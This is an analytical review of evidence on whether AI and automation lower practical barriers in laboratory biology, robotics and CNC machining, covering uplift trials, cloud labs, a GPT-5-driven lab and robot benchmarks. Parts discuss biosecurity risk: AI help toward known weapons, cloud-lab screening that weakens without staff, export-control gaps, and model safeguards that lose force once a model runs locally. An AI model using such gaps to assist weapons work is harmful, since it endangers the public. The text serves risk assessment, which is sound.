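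Both groups could watch videos, so the trial measured how much AI adds to a good library of demonstrations. In the internet group, 55% of the beginners managed to grow cells with no mentor and no AI. The researchers had expected the group to do worse, because people usually learn this task from a mentor. The result gives some support, at least for that task, to Brent and McKelvey's claim that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier.

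Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the change probably didn't come from one group having a harder time.

The AI group did worst relative to the internet group at assembling DNA, and the main reason seems to be wrong information rather than poor manual skill. The task depended on choosing exactly the right pieces and materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the correct ones about as often as the others. This complicates the idea that AI supplies the knowledge and the person lacks only manual skill. AI helped most clearly on a task that demands practised hand-eye skill, and it didn't improve the final result of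 a task where the main difficulty was getting information exactly right. The DNA assembly result may go out of date soonest, because newer models make fewer mistakes about such information.

Heavier users of AI didn't do noticeably better either. Use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Hong and colleagues tested the link only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for heavier users, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, and uploading more images made no visible difference. They take this as a sign that using a model well is a skill that participants hadn't picked up from a four-hour course. That may be right, but the data can't establish it, because nobody assigned people to use AI more or less. Those who were stuck had more reason to ask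 questions, so a model could be helping and heavy users would still look no better than light ones.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had the opposite problem, because too many people could do the task without AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024. The task was to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, which took about three days.

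Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but it also describes one success at the first attempt and one more at the second, which makes two. The difference between the groups is therefore one or two people, which is too small to support a conclusion. Staff also helped people who got stuck, sometimes by helping them word a question for the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say its results are "consistent with" uplift.

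The pilot is better known for an error the team noticed while preparing it. The version of ChatGPT they first tried, which could take in and produce speech and video as well as text, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found the speech and video distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The red button error seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, so it didn't affect the comparison of the two groups. But o1's answers were often so long and detailed that people lost time sifting through them.

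The red button illustrates a general weakness of remote advice. A model trained on descriptions of laboratories can describe typical equipment, but the beginner's machine may differ. An experienced technician would ignore the instruction at once, while a beginner might spend ten minutes looking for the button. This is a small example of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about adjusting advice to local conditions, though a model with a good enough view of the bench could avoid this particular error.

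Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a team learns more by recording closely where each person gets stuck. Close observation did find things a success rate would have missed. But without a comparison large enough to rule out luck, nobody can tell whether the model caused the successes the observers describe. Active Site's step-by-step records suggest that a large trial can provide some close observation as well as some of that statistical evidence.

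### Better than experts, on paper

Results from written tests look very different. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. On questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, human experts in biology scored 44%. The best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or a little above 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that include photographs of the kind a confused beginner might send.

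The Institute also compared non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for a demanding virology procedure with people who had only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. If 40% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for instance, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 76% of the AI group had, which is less than twice the share.

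The outcome in that study was a document. The Institute has carried out selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them workable, but this shows only that a competent person can follow them. It also reports internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard practical tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That seems to contradict the Active Site result, but the same doubt applies to both, because people who persist with an experiment for longer have more occasions to consult a model and are also more likely to finish. Until the Institute publishes the success rate of comparable people without AI, the novices' success doesn't show how much the model helped, particularly as more than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at growing cells.

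*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison done on a computer ("in silico") rather than in a laboratory. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and attempted eight sets of difficult problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so people with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often and still got most questions wrong.

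Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert results, but experts did better on the molecular biology test. On a set of virology questions, for example, novices with AI averaged 0.277, experts 0.222 and novices without AI 0.051. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

On one of the eight tests, a long virology design problem, novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this turned a search into a reading exercise. If so, much of AI's help on the other tests came from finding and selecting explicit knowledge. This result is less certain than the others because the instructions to participants contained a mistake and the models refused some requests.

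Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their evidence supports the claim about expertise but hardly bears on tacit knowledge, since nobody in the study touched any equipment. They call the effect in physical laboratories an open question. They also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure counts people who didn't describe a problem, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

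### What gets lost between the answer and the bench

The gap between written tests and bench results is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, compares the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues with the Active Site trial and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while Active Site's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, or risk ratio. At a starting accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval converts to a risk ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which just overlaps Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The review's inference is probably still right, because the central estimates are far apart and the two studies used models of about the same generation. The tasks were so different, though, that the exact size of the gap means little.

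Part of the explanation is that experts write the exam questions, using the correct technical terms and including the observation needed to answer them. A beginner at the bench has to make that observation herself before a model can help.

A beginner who asks a model for help has to describe her problem accurately and then carry out the advice correctly. Suppose she manages the first six times in ten and the second half the time. With an adviser who is right 50% of the time, she would solve 15% of her problems (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), and with one who is right 90% of the time, she would solve 27%. The adviser's score on a written test would rise by 40 points, but she would solve only 12 more problems in every 100. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the person's own part in the work limits the result.

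Some of this loss occurs even without handwork. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but people who don't know a subject can reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one. But the novices with AI beat the models on one unusually difficult set of short-answer questions.

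Errors also do more damage at the bench than on a test, because a wrong instruction early in an experiment can spoil a week's work without any visible sign until the end. Beginners are badly placed to catch such errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when novices with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Novices without AI were right even less often, at about 35%.

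Finally, a test that compares a model with an expert doesn't measure what the beginner would have found without the model, and a free video by a competent technician is a strong alternative. A model could answer questions better than any expert and still add little for a beginner whose problem is an unsteady hand.

### Newer models and more experienced people

The models in the Active Site trial are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. The evidence from the second half of 2026 is mainly from written tests run by companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 0.58 on a virology troubleshooting test where experts average 0.221. That score is weak evidence about beginners at the bench, because one of the models in the Active Site trial had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on the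 original version of the test.

Anthropic has also run planning exercises with scientists. In one, for an earlier model, Mythos 5, it paired six biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outscored all three pairs that had one. In the September exercise, which had five pairs, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell whose plans were whose. These exercises show that AI can narrow the gap between a generalist and a specialist, but they don't measure uplift because every pair had the model. Seven of the nine September participants thought they couldn't have done the task without it.

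According to the same documents, protocols from Mythos 5 remained superficial until an expert refined them, and the model underestimated how often laboratory work fails when many steps depend on one another. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Hong and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their beginners, but the users here had much more training.

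Anthropic nevertheless treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and restricts the model accordingly. It calls this a conservative judgement and says it's hard to be fully confident either way. The caution seems reasonable, since the only large bench trial is old and couldn't have reliably detected a doubling. Anthropic also judged that the model can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this second judgement may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero.

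*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique of the Active Site trial, argues that novices are the wrong people to study because AI will make experts dangerous first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's chemistry testers similarly reported that Mythos 5 was more useful to people with more expertise. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they had excluded everyone with real experience, so they were unlikely to find one. The argument that experts gain more is plausible, and a trial could test it by giving experienced people unfamiliar but harmless lab work, though no such trial appears to have been published. Experts may instead gain less, since they already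 know much of what a model would tell them.

In an account published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers explains why such studies are rare. Setting up the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during the trial. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't run a trial like this each time. The researcher proposes separate trials about twice a year, which would show how well the quicker written tests predict practical results. He admits that this works only when a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

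Money seems to be less of an obstacle than staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known written test of biology skills, and most of the cost doesn't depend on how many models the participants use. Trials with experts would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. The researcher also recommends Active Site as a place to work and to fund, so he has an interest in more trials, but his figures are fair evidence that they are affordable.

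He thinks a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial would be much easier to interpret now that there's a baseline. A trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a gain that large. He also warns that trials may underestimate what people achieve outside them, because participants are slow to learn to use AI well and other companies take months to build tools around a new model. On the other hand, Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and its participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. A person working alone would have none of that help. Hong and colleagues add that their estimate doesn't cover models connected to equipment that automates laboratory work, since participants in their trial did all the work by hand.

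## Can robots and remotely operated laboratories do the handwork?

Machines can take over laboratory handwork in two ways. A company can use specialised equipment to run experiments for remote customers, or engineers can build general-purpose robots that use the same tools and rooms as people. Companies have sold remote experiments for years, while general-purpose robots are improving quickly but still fail at many jobs that need dexterity. The difference also matters for security, because customers of a remote laboratory have to tell the company what the work is.

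### Sending an experiment to a cloud lab

A cloud lab is a laboratory whose automated equipment customers operate remotely through software. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) describes robots that measure out liquids and magnetic conveyor belts that link instruments worth millions of dollars. The machines work around the clock, and the customer needs only a web browser.

Somebody has to turn the customer's request into steps that machines can follow. One early company, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), supplied ready-made scripts for standard experiments and worked with scientists who wanted something else. Each step became a piece of code, and customers received the data as the machines produced them.

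Choosing a standard script is like choosing a loaf from the bread machine's menu, because somebody has already worked out how to do the experiment on those particular machines. An unusual experiment needs a person who understands both the science and the equipment. Engineers have rearranged the work so that a robot arm only has to move identical plastic plates between fixed positions, rather than imitate a technician's hands, which is deskilling in Gourlay's sense.

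Sources disagree about how easily a stranger could use a cloud lab. Ireland's *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science* (2022) reported that two companies in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use a world-class set of instruments. A biologist's post, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, responds to more alarming claims of this kind. It argues that only a handful of commercial cloud labs exist, that their services are limited, and that customers must do a lot of setup before anything runs.

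The post links to *Documenting Cloud Labs* (Lee, Persaud and colleagues, 2025), a RAND survey that catalogues these laboratories and examines how they could enable bad actors. A survey like this can establish which services are available, but it can't measure how far an untrained customer would get. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a service that is rare and awkward now can still be worth planning for. Cloud labs may also become more common. The *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, supports cloud labs that would give American researchers more access to good instruments and produce data for training AI models.

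In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative that draws on interviews with 21 experts, Teran reports that ordinary language models can now write the code for liquid-handling robots. Somebody who can't program can therefore describe the job in plain language. But Teran also found that few laboratories have such robots, and that even advanced ones typically need physical help from a person. Teran says that cloud labs are removing the need for years of hands-on training. That is probably true for a customer whose experiment suits the equipment, but somebody at the laboratory still needs the training.

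### What GPT-5 did and what the staff did

The largest published demonstration of an AI system running experiments in a cloud lab came in February 2026. OpenAI had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to lower the cost of making proteins without growing living cells. In this method, scientists mix cell extract with DNA and many other ingredients, and the mixture makes the protein. The ingredients affect one another, so people find it hard to guess which combination is cheapest. The test product was a harmless protein that glows green.

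GPT-5 proposed batches of mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and the laboratory made them and measured the glow. The results then went back to GPT-5 for the next round. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system ran six rounds and tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

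*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' technical paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, attributes 29,527 mixtures to the six rounds that GPT-5 designed and gives 36,000 as the total for the project. The record figures come from tests in small tubes, which the paper describes as manual. In the robots' plates, the $422 mixture produced about a tenth as much protein as in a tube, and only slightly more than the earlier record-holder's mixture did. Another of GPT-5's mixtures, at $430 a gram, did almost three times as well as the earlier record-holder's in the plates, although its results varied a lot. So the saving is real, but measuring it depended partly on manual work.

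People were involved throughout. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, says that humans chose the problem, the objective and the limits on the model's work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and prepared, loaded and cleared away the materials.

The staff also solved problems along the way. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures on the same plate gave widely different results, with a spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff changed some of the stock solutions and tested them by hand, which brought the typical spread down to 17%. The model had found the problem in the data, but fixing it required someone who knew how liquids behave in that equipment. GPT-5 also suggested more than twenty new ingredients, and the team bought those it could find.

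The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, but the team changed several things at once, so nobody can separate their effects. The team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and the rival laboratory's paper describing the record, and the staff had switched to a better DNA template and a better cell extract. Michael Jewett, who led the rival team, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own, according to Buntz. But GPT-5 had proposed the most important money-saving substitution in Jewett's paper before it had access to the paper.

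Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, but that is the error rate of the model and the checking software together. The software had already rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. Of the two flawed plates, one called for more liquid than the limit allowed, and the other lacked nearly all the ingredients because of a bug in the model's code. The software's role matters because Ginkgo's staff had written into it what they knew about their machines.

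Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the system worked "with minimal human involvement", while OpenAI listed as a limitation that practical laboratory details still need experienced operators. Both descriptions are fair. The staff spent little effort on each mixture because they could write a protocol once and use it for thousands, but that effort was skilled. Automation had concentrated the tacit skill in a small team and spread its benefits over many experiments. The team also integrated the model, software, materials and robots.

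The project doesn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison group and the people who ordered the work were partners in it. It also suited automation unusually well, because every mixture followed the same steps and the product glowed, so a machine could score each attempt without human judgement. The success carried over only partly to other products. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory method detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. A beginner therefore can't assume that the robots will manage a task the laboratory has never done.

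### Robots that use the tools people use

Cloud labs are designed to avoid the need for dexterity. A robot working at an ordinary bench would need something closer to human hands, and the best evidence about robots with that kind of dexterity comes from outside laboratories.

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this type. In a test on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them in the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that this was a proof of concept at two plants, in Hungary and Germany, and that the company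 didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long each took.

Those omissions limit what we can conclude from the 96% figure. If the robot made 25 attempts and 24 worked, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 99%. With a thousand attempts, the interval would be much narrower. Errors also add up over a long procedure. If a laboratory procedure needed fifty movements, each 96% reliable, and any slip ruined the work, the robot would complete it about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot sorting car brackets, which can pick up one it has dropped. It applies better to biology, where many slips are harder to undo and may go unnoticed.

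DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in its own laboratory, including measuring out liquid with a pipette. 凤凰网 reports that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. These gains are relative, so how often the robot pipettes correctly can't be worked out from them. For example, a robot whose success rate doubled from 20% would still fail three times in five.

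Results for the previous model, from July 2026, are more informative because they give separate figures for each task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects them:

| Task | Hardware | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Hand with fingers | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Hand with fingers | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Hand with fingers | 44% |
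| Closing a zip-top bag | Hand with fingers | 40% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Simple gripper | 90% |
| General picking and placing | Simple gripper | 74% |

The same robot, with the same hands, produced both light bulb results. Putting a bulb in requires the robot to line up the thread and feel its way into the socket, while taking one out mostly requires turning. Someone who saw only the unscrewing would have badly overestimated the robot's skill with bulbs. DeepMind said that work with several fingers remains challenging. The simple gripper did better, which is consistent with cloud labs, where designers get good results by adapting the task to a plain machine.

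Language models can also control robots without being built for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced a task five times, then attempted it in ten scenes with new rooms and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the next best in 43.

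GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes were unevenly spread across tasks. It never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart, and those three tasks supplied 30 of its successes. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the rest. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Cloth is floppy and a loaded rack has little free space, whereas piano keys have fixed positions.

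The scoring was also more forgiving than laboratory work. In one task the robot could spill up to 5% of the water it poured through a coffee dripper and still succeed. The first task in the Active Site trial was measuring very small volumes of liquid, where a 5% spill would be a serious error. A simulation also can't reproduce everything that goes wrong with real objects, so a robot that scores well in one may do worse in a kitchen. The test shows that a general model can work out what a physical task requires and improve over five tries, which is a real advance but only part of what a skilled technician does.

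In Anthropic's robot tests, a model's ability depended heavily on how people connected it to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In that arrangement, much of the physical skill is in the controller, and the language model contributes something closer to a supervisor's judgement.

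The trained controllers learn their skill from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that somebody steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. Collins expected machines to acquire somatic tacit knowledge in roughly this way, without anyone putting it into words. The designer had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots with only cameras learned both once they had enough demonstrations, and he admits he "wildly underestimated" them. His mistake is a reason to distrust confident claims about what robots will never do. However, this method requires demonstrations from someone who can already do the task, and people have recorded far more demonstrations of kitchen work than of unusual laboratory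 work.

Robots are improving fast enough that any figure here may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the share of tasks in robot-control tests that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to late November. Two general language models now rank above every system built specially for robots. On precision tasks, which had seen no measurable progress for a year, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in the same three months. These seem to be the odds of beating an older system, so robots aren't necessarily 21 times as likely to finish a task. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

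Playground projects that if the recent pace holds, the top system will finish 90% of the hardest tasks on one real-robot test within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from the interest its projection attracts. Still, most of the recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, and it would be unwise to base security policy on robots staying clumsy.

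### An operator who can refuse

Customers of a cloud lab don't have to do the handwork themselves, but they must send the lab the whole experiment in writing. The covert programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied learned slowly partly because they couldn't consult outsiders, and using a cloud lab also means involving outsiders.

According to an article on Softnews, cloud labs say they review planned experiments and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous. They also say their digital records make users easier to monitor than in a traditional laboratory. In the same article, Philippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, says laboratories claim to work only with trusted partners but are very keen to expand their market. The records are useful only if someone who understands them reviews them and is willing to lose a sale, so the rules for accepting customers matter.

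Customers' experiments currently get more scrutiny than a paper review alone would provide, because automation is incomplete and staff still do some of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols for the GPT-5 project and handled the materials, so they knew what the robots were making. Customers with little skill or an unusual request need the most help from staff, and each person who helps might recognise dangerous work. A customer whose experiment fits a standard script deals with fewer people, but the laboratory's staff already know what the script does.

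That protection will weaken as laboratories need fewer staff. Teran expected progress within 6 to 18 months towards automated rooms that need no people, and warned that oversight that relies on trained scientists noticing something wrong would then stop working. Designers would have to build the checks into the software. There would also be nobody to catch innocent mistakes, so the customer might get less reliable work along with less scrutiny.

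The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that cloud labs make export controls harder to apply. Governments designed much of the export control system around shipments of equipment, but cloud labs let customers abroad use equipment that is never shipped to them.

A capable general-purpose robot would change the trade-off more than a better cloud lab would, because its owner could keep it in a private room. The company that supplies the robot's controlling model might still be able to refuse harmful requests. Alongside its November announcement, DeepMind released a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. One of its general models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier robot-reasoning model, according to 凤凰网. But the supplier has less control over such a safeguard once the model runs on the robot itself,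 as with downloadable language models, and Google DeepMind (2026) already offers an on-robot version to selected partners.

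## Do computer-controlled machines and live guidance replace the machinist?

Engineers began automating machining, a skilled trade, in the 1950s, long before humanoid robots entered factories. A machinist shapes metal by cutting it away, for example on a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool. Machinists used to follow an engineering drawing by working the machine's wheels and levers by hand. With computer numerical control (CNC), a program moves the tool instead. Scholars have argued for about fifty years over how this affected skill, so the record of research on automation is much longer for machining than for laboratory work.

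### Where the machinist's skill went

In 1974 the political economist Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the thinking in a job from the doing, so that planners and engineers keep the thinking and workers are left with simple tasks that lower-paid people can do. He thought the growth of office jobs showed that managers had taken the mental work out of production, while other scholars saw it as a sign that work was becoming more skilled.

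The historian David Noble tested this kind of argument on machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). He denied that technology develops by a logic of its own and traced how corporations, universities and the military had shaped numerical control, which calculates a machine's movements from a mathematical description of the part. His main evidence was a rival method that lost out to numerical control. In 1946 and 1947, engineers at General Electric built a machine that recorded a machinist's movements and then repeated them. According to a summary of Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the company's managers considered this method defective because they still needed a machinist to make the recording. General Electric had just been through the largest strike in its history, over the replacement of machinists by less skilled workers.

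Recording a skilled person's movements lost to numerical control, but it may have been the better way to capture somatic skill, since engineers now train robots in a similar way. The planners of numerical control assumed that writing the programs would be trivial because they didn't know how much tacit skill machinists used. The military spent $62 million on development, and the early machines performed poorly.

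Noble's account leaves out some of the reasons for choosing numerical control over recording a machinist's movements. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, note that the first numerically controlled tools cut parts for helicopter rotors, which needed more precision than even skilled operators could readily achieve. Recording an operator would not have solved this problem, because a recording can't be more precise than the person recorded.

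Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to a memorial by the Society for the History of Technology. B. Kuttner, the president of a tooling firm, and James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, argued about it on the letters page of the New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that numerical control was the opposite of deskilling. He accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but said that they had fewer than 10% of the installed machines and that small workshops were the typical users. Fallows admired Noble's history but was far less persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner's livelihood depended on the technology, but his point about small workshops is a good one, because Noble had studied the industry where managers had the most reason to split the job. In a small shop, the same person might write the program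 and run the machine.

Surveys of firms gave mixed answers. Boustan and colleagues summarise three:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Keefe (1991) | Workshops that adopted CNC replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders |
| Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997) | Plants that added computer-assisted production didn't hire more college graduates |
| Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) | Firms with CNC wanted more skill from newly hired machine operators |

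All three compared firms that bought the machines with firms that didn't. Boustan and colleagues point out that firms that adopt new technology may also be bigger or better managed, which could explain the differences. To try to avoid this problem, they estimated each industry's later exposure from the mix of tools it had in 1958, before the technology spread. By this measure, CNC made up less than 5% of the tools in every industry they studied in the early 1970s, and up to 40% by value in aircraft manufacturing by 1990. More exposed industries ended up with more workers in total, including more college graduates, but fewer people with no education beyond high school. Some of the new work was in installing, programming and repairing the machines.

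Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, concluded from research in several countries that effective automation generally enhances human skill rather than replacing it. A firm that automates badly may instead lose its skilled people.

These studies measure who had jobs rather than who could make a part, so they don't rule out deskilling. An industry can hire more engineers while the person at each machine needs less skill than before, and Keefe's finding suggests that this happened in some workshops. Once a skilled programmer has written a program for a numerically controlled machine, other people with the same kind of machine can copy it and use it without knowing how to write one. Whoever runs the machine still needs the skill to clamp the metal, tell the machine where the metal is, and notice when a tool is wearing out or the cut sounds wrong.

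### AI that writes the program

Early attempts to write machine programs with language models gave poor results, although programming would seem to be the part of the trade where these models are most likely to help, because the programs are text files. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote better programs than its predecessor but could handle only simple operations such as drilling.

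Karvonen (2025), an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket engine parts, described a harder test in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*. He asked the leading models of April 2025 for a plan to make a small brass part that most machinists would consider routine. Most of the models couldn't describe the part correctly from its picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features about one time in four, but its plans didn't account for how a long, thin part bends and vibrates under the tool, and they usually clamped the part in a way that blocked access for the next cut.

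Karvonen attributed this to tacit knowledge. Machinists don't write down every consideration behind a set-up, because it is quicker to teach a newcomer at the machine, so the models had little to learn from. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge is relational, since a machinist could explain the clamping error in a sentence. Karvonen thought simulation might supply some of the missing data.

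A later test found some progress. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded Amodo, asked models to plan how to make two parts on a lathe from engineering drawings. He scored each plan on 30 to 50 yes-or-no checks. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, usually put the operations in a sensible order, and all of them noticed when a piece of metal was too short to hold safely. But no model produced a fully working plan for the harder part. They sometimes forgot a step that they had got right elsewhere, and asking them to review their own work didn't raise their scores. Andy argues that even a plan that passes 90% of the checks will generally fail, because one error usually spoils the steps after it.

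The most recent results come from *MillBill* (November 2026), a paper on a system for programming milling machines, which cut with a rotating tool. Conventional software recognises the features of a part, drafts a standard plan, generates the tool's movements and simulates the cut, while a language model only revises the plan. The researchers tested the system on 100 ordinary parts from a public library and compared it with AI agents that wrote all their own code. The score is the share of the part's surface that ends up within 0.1 mm of the design.

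| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill with its language model | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |
| Agent using GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Agent using MillBill's own language model | 7.9% | 38.99% |

The language model added less than half a percentage point to the conventional software's score. Working alone, the same model did worse than an uncut block of metal, which would have scored 10.6%. So nearly all of the system's ability came from software that engineers had built knowledge of the trade into over decades. The GPT-6 Astra agent's result is more surprising. It wrote its own code and came within about three points of MillBill, and it was slightly ahead when the researchers halved the permitted error to 0.05 mm. Judging by Karvonen's test, the general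 models of early 2025 couldn't have come close.

These percentages don't measure how many parts would be usable. A part with 99% of its surface right can still be scrap if the other 1% is a hole that a bolt has to go through. The cutting was also simulated, without clamping, vibration, tool wear or bending of the tool, and Gemini's plans went wrong on clamping and vibration in Karvonen's test. Ninety of the 100 parts needed more than one set-up, so somebody would have to take the part out, turn it and clamp it again accurately. *MillBill* is therefore good evidence that software can write programs for many ordinary parts, but it did not test whether a beginner could make the parts from those programs.

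*Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) describes a model that checks a lathe's program and a picture of its control screen together for errors in either. It did better when given a few examples. This helps with mistakes that appear on a screen, but a loose clamp may not show up there until the part moves.

### AI that designs the part

All of this assumes that somebody already has a correct design. Designers work in CAD (computer-aided design) software, and several groups tested AI systems on it in 2026.

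Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 100 tasks in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*. The systems had to produce a part from a written description, build one and then modify it, or reconstruct one from an engineering drawing. Each attempt's score combined the overall shape with the named dimensions. The best overall average was 61%. On drawings, the best system averaged 85%, up from 63% for the same developer's previous model, but no system averaged more than 44% on building and then modifying. About 30% of all attempts scored zero, and five tasks defeated every system. Chen and colleagues work for a company that develops AI for CAD, and they say a good score doesn't certify that anyone can manufacture the part.

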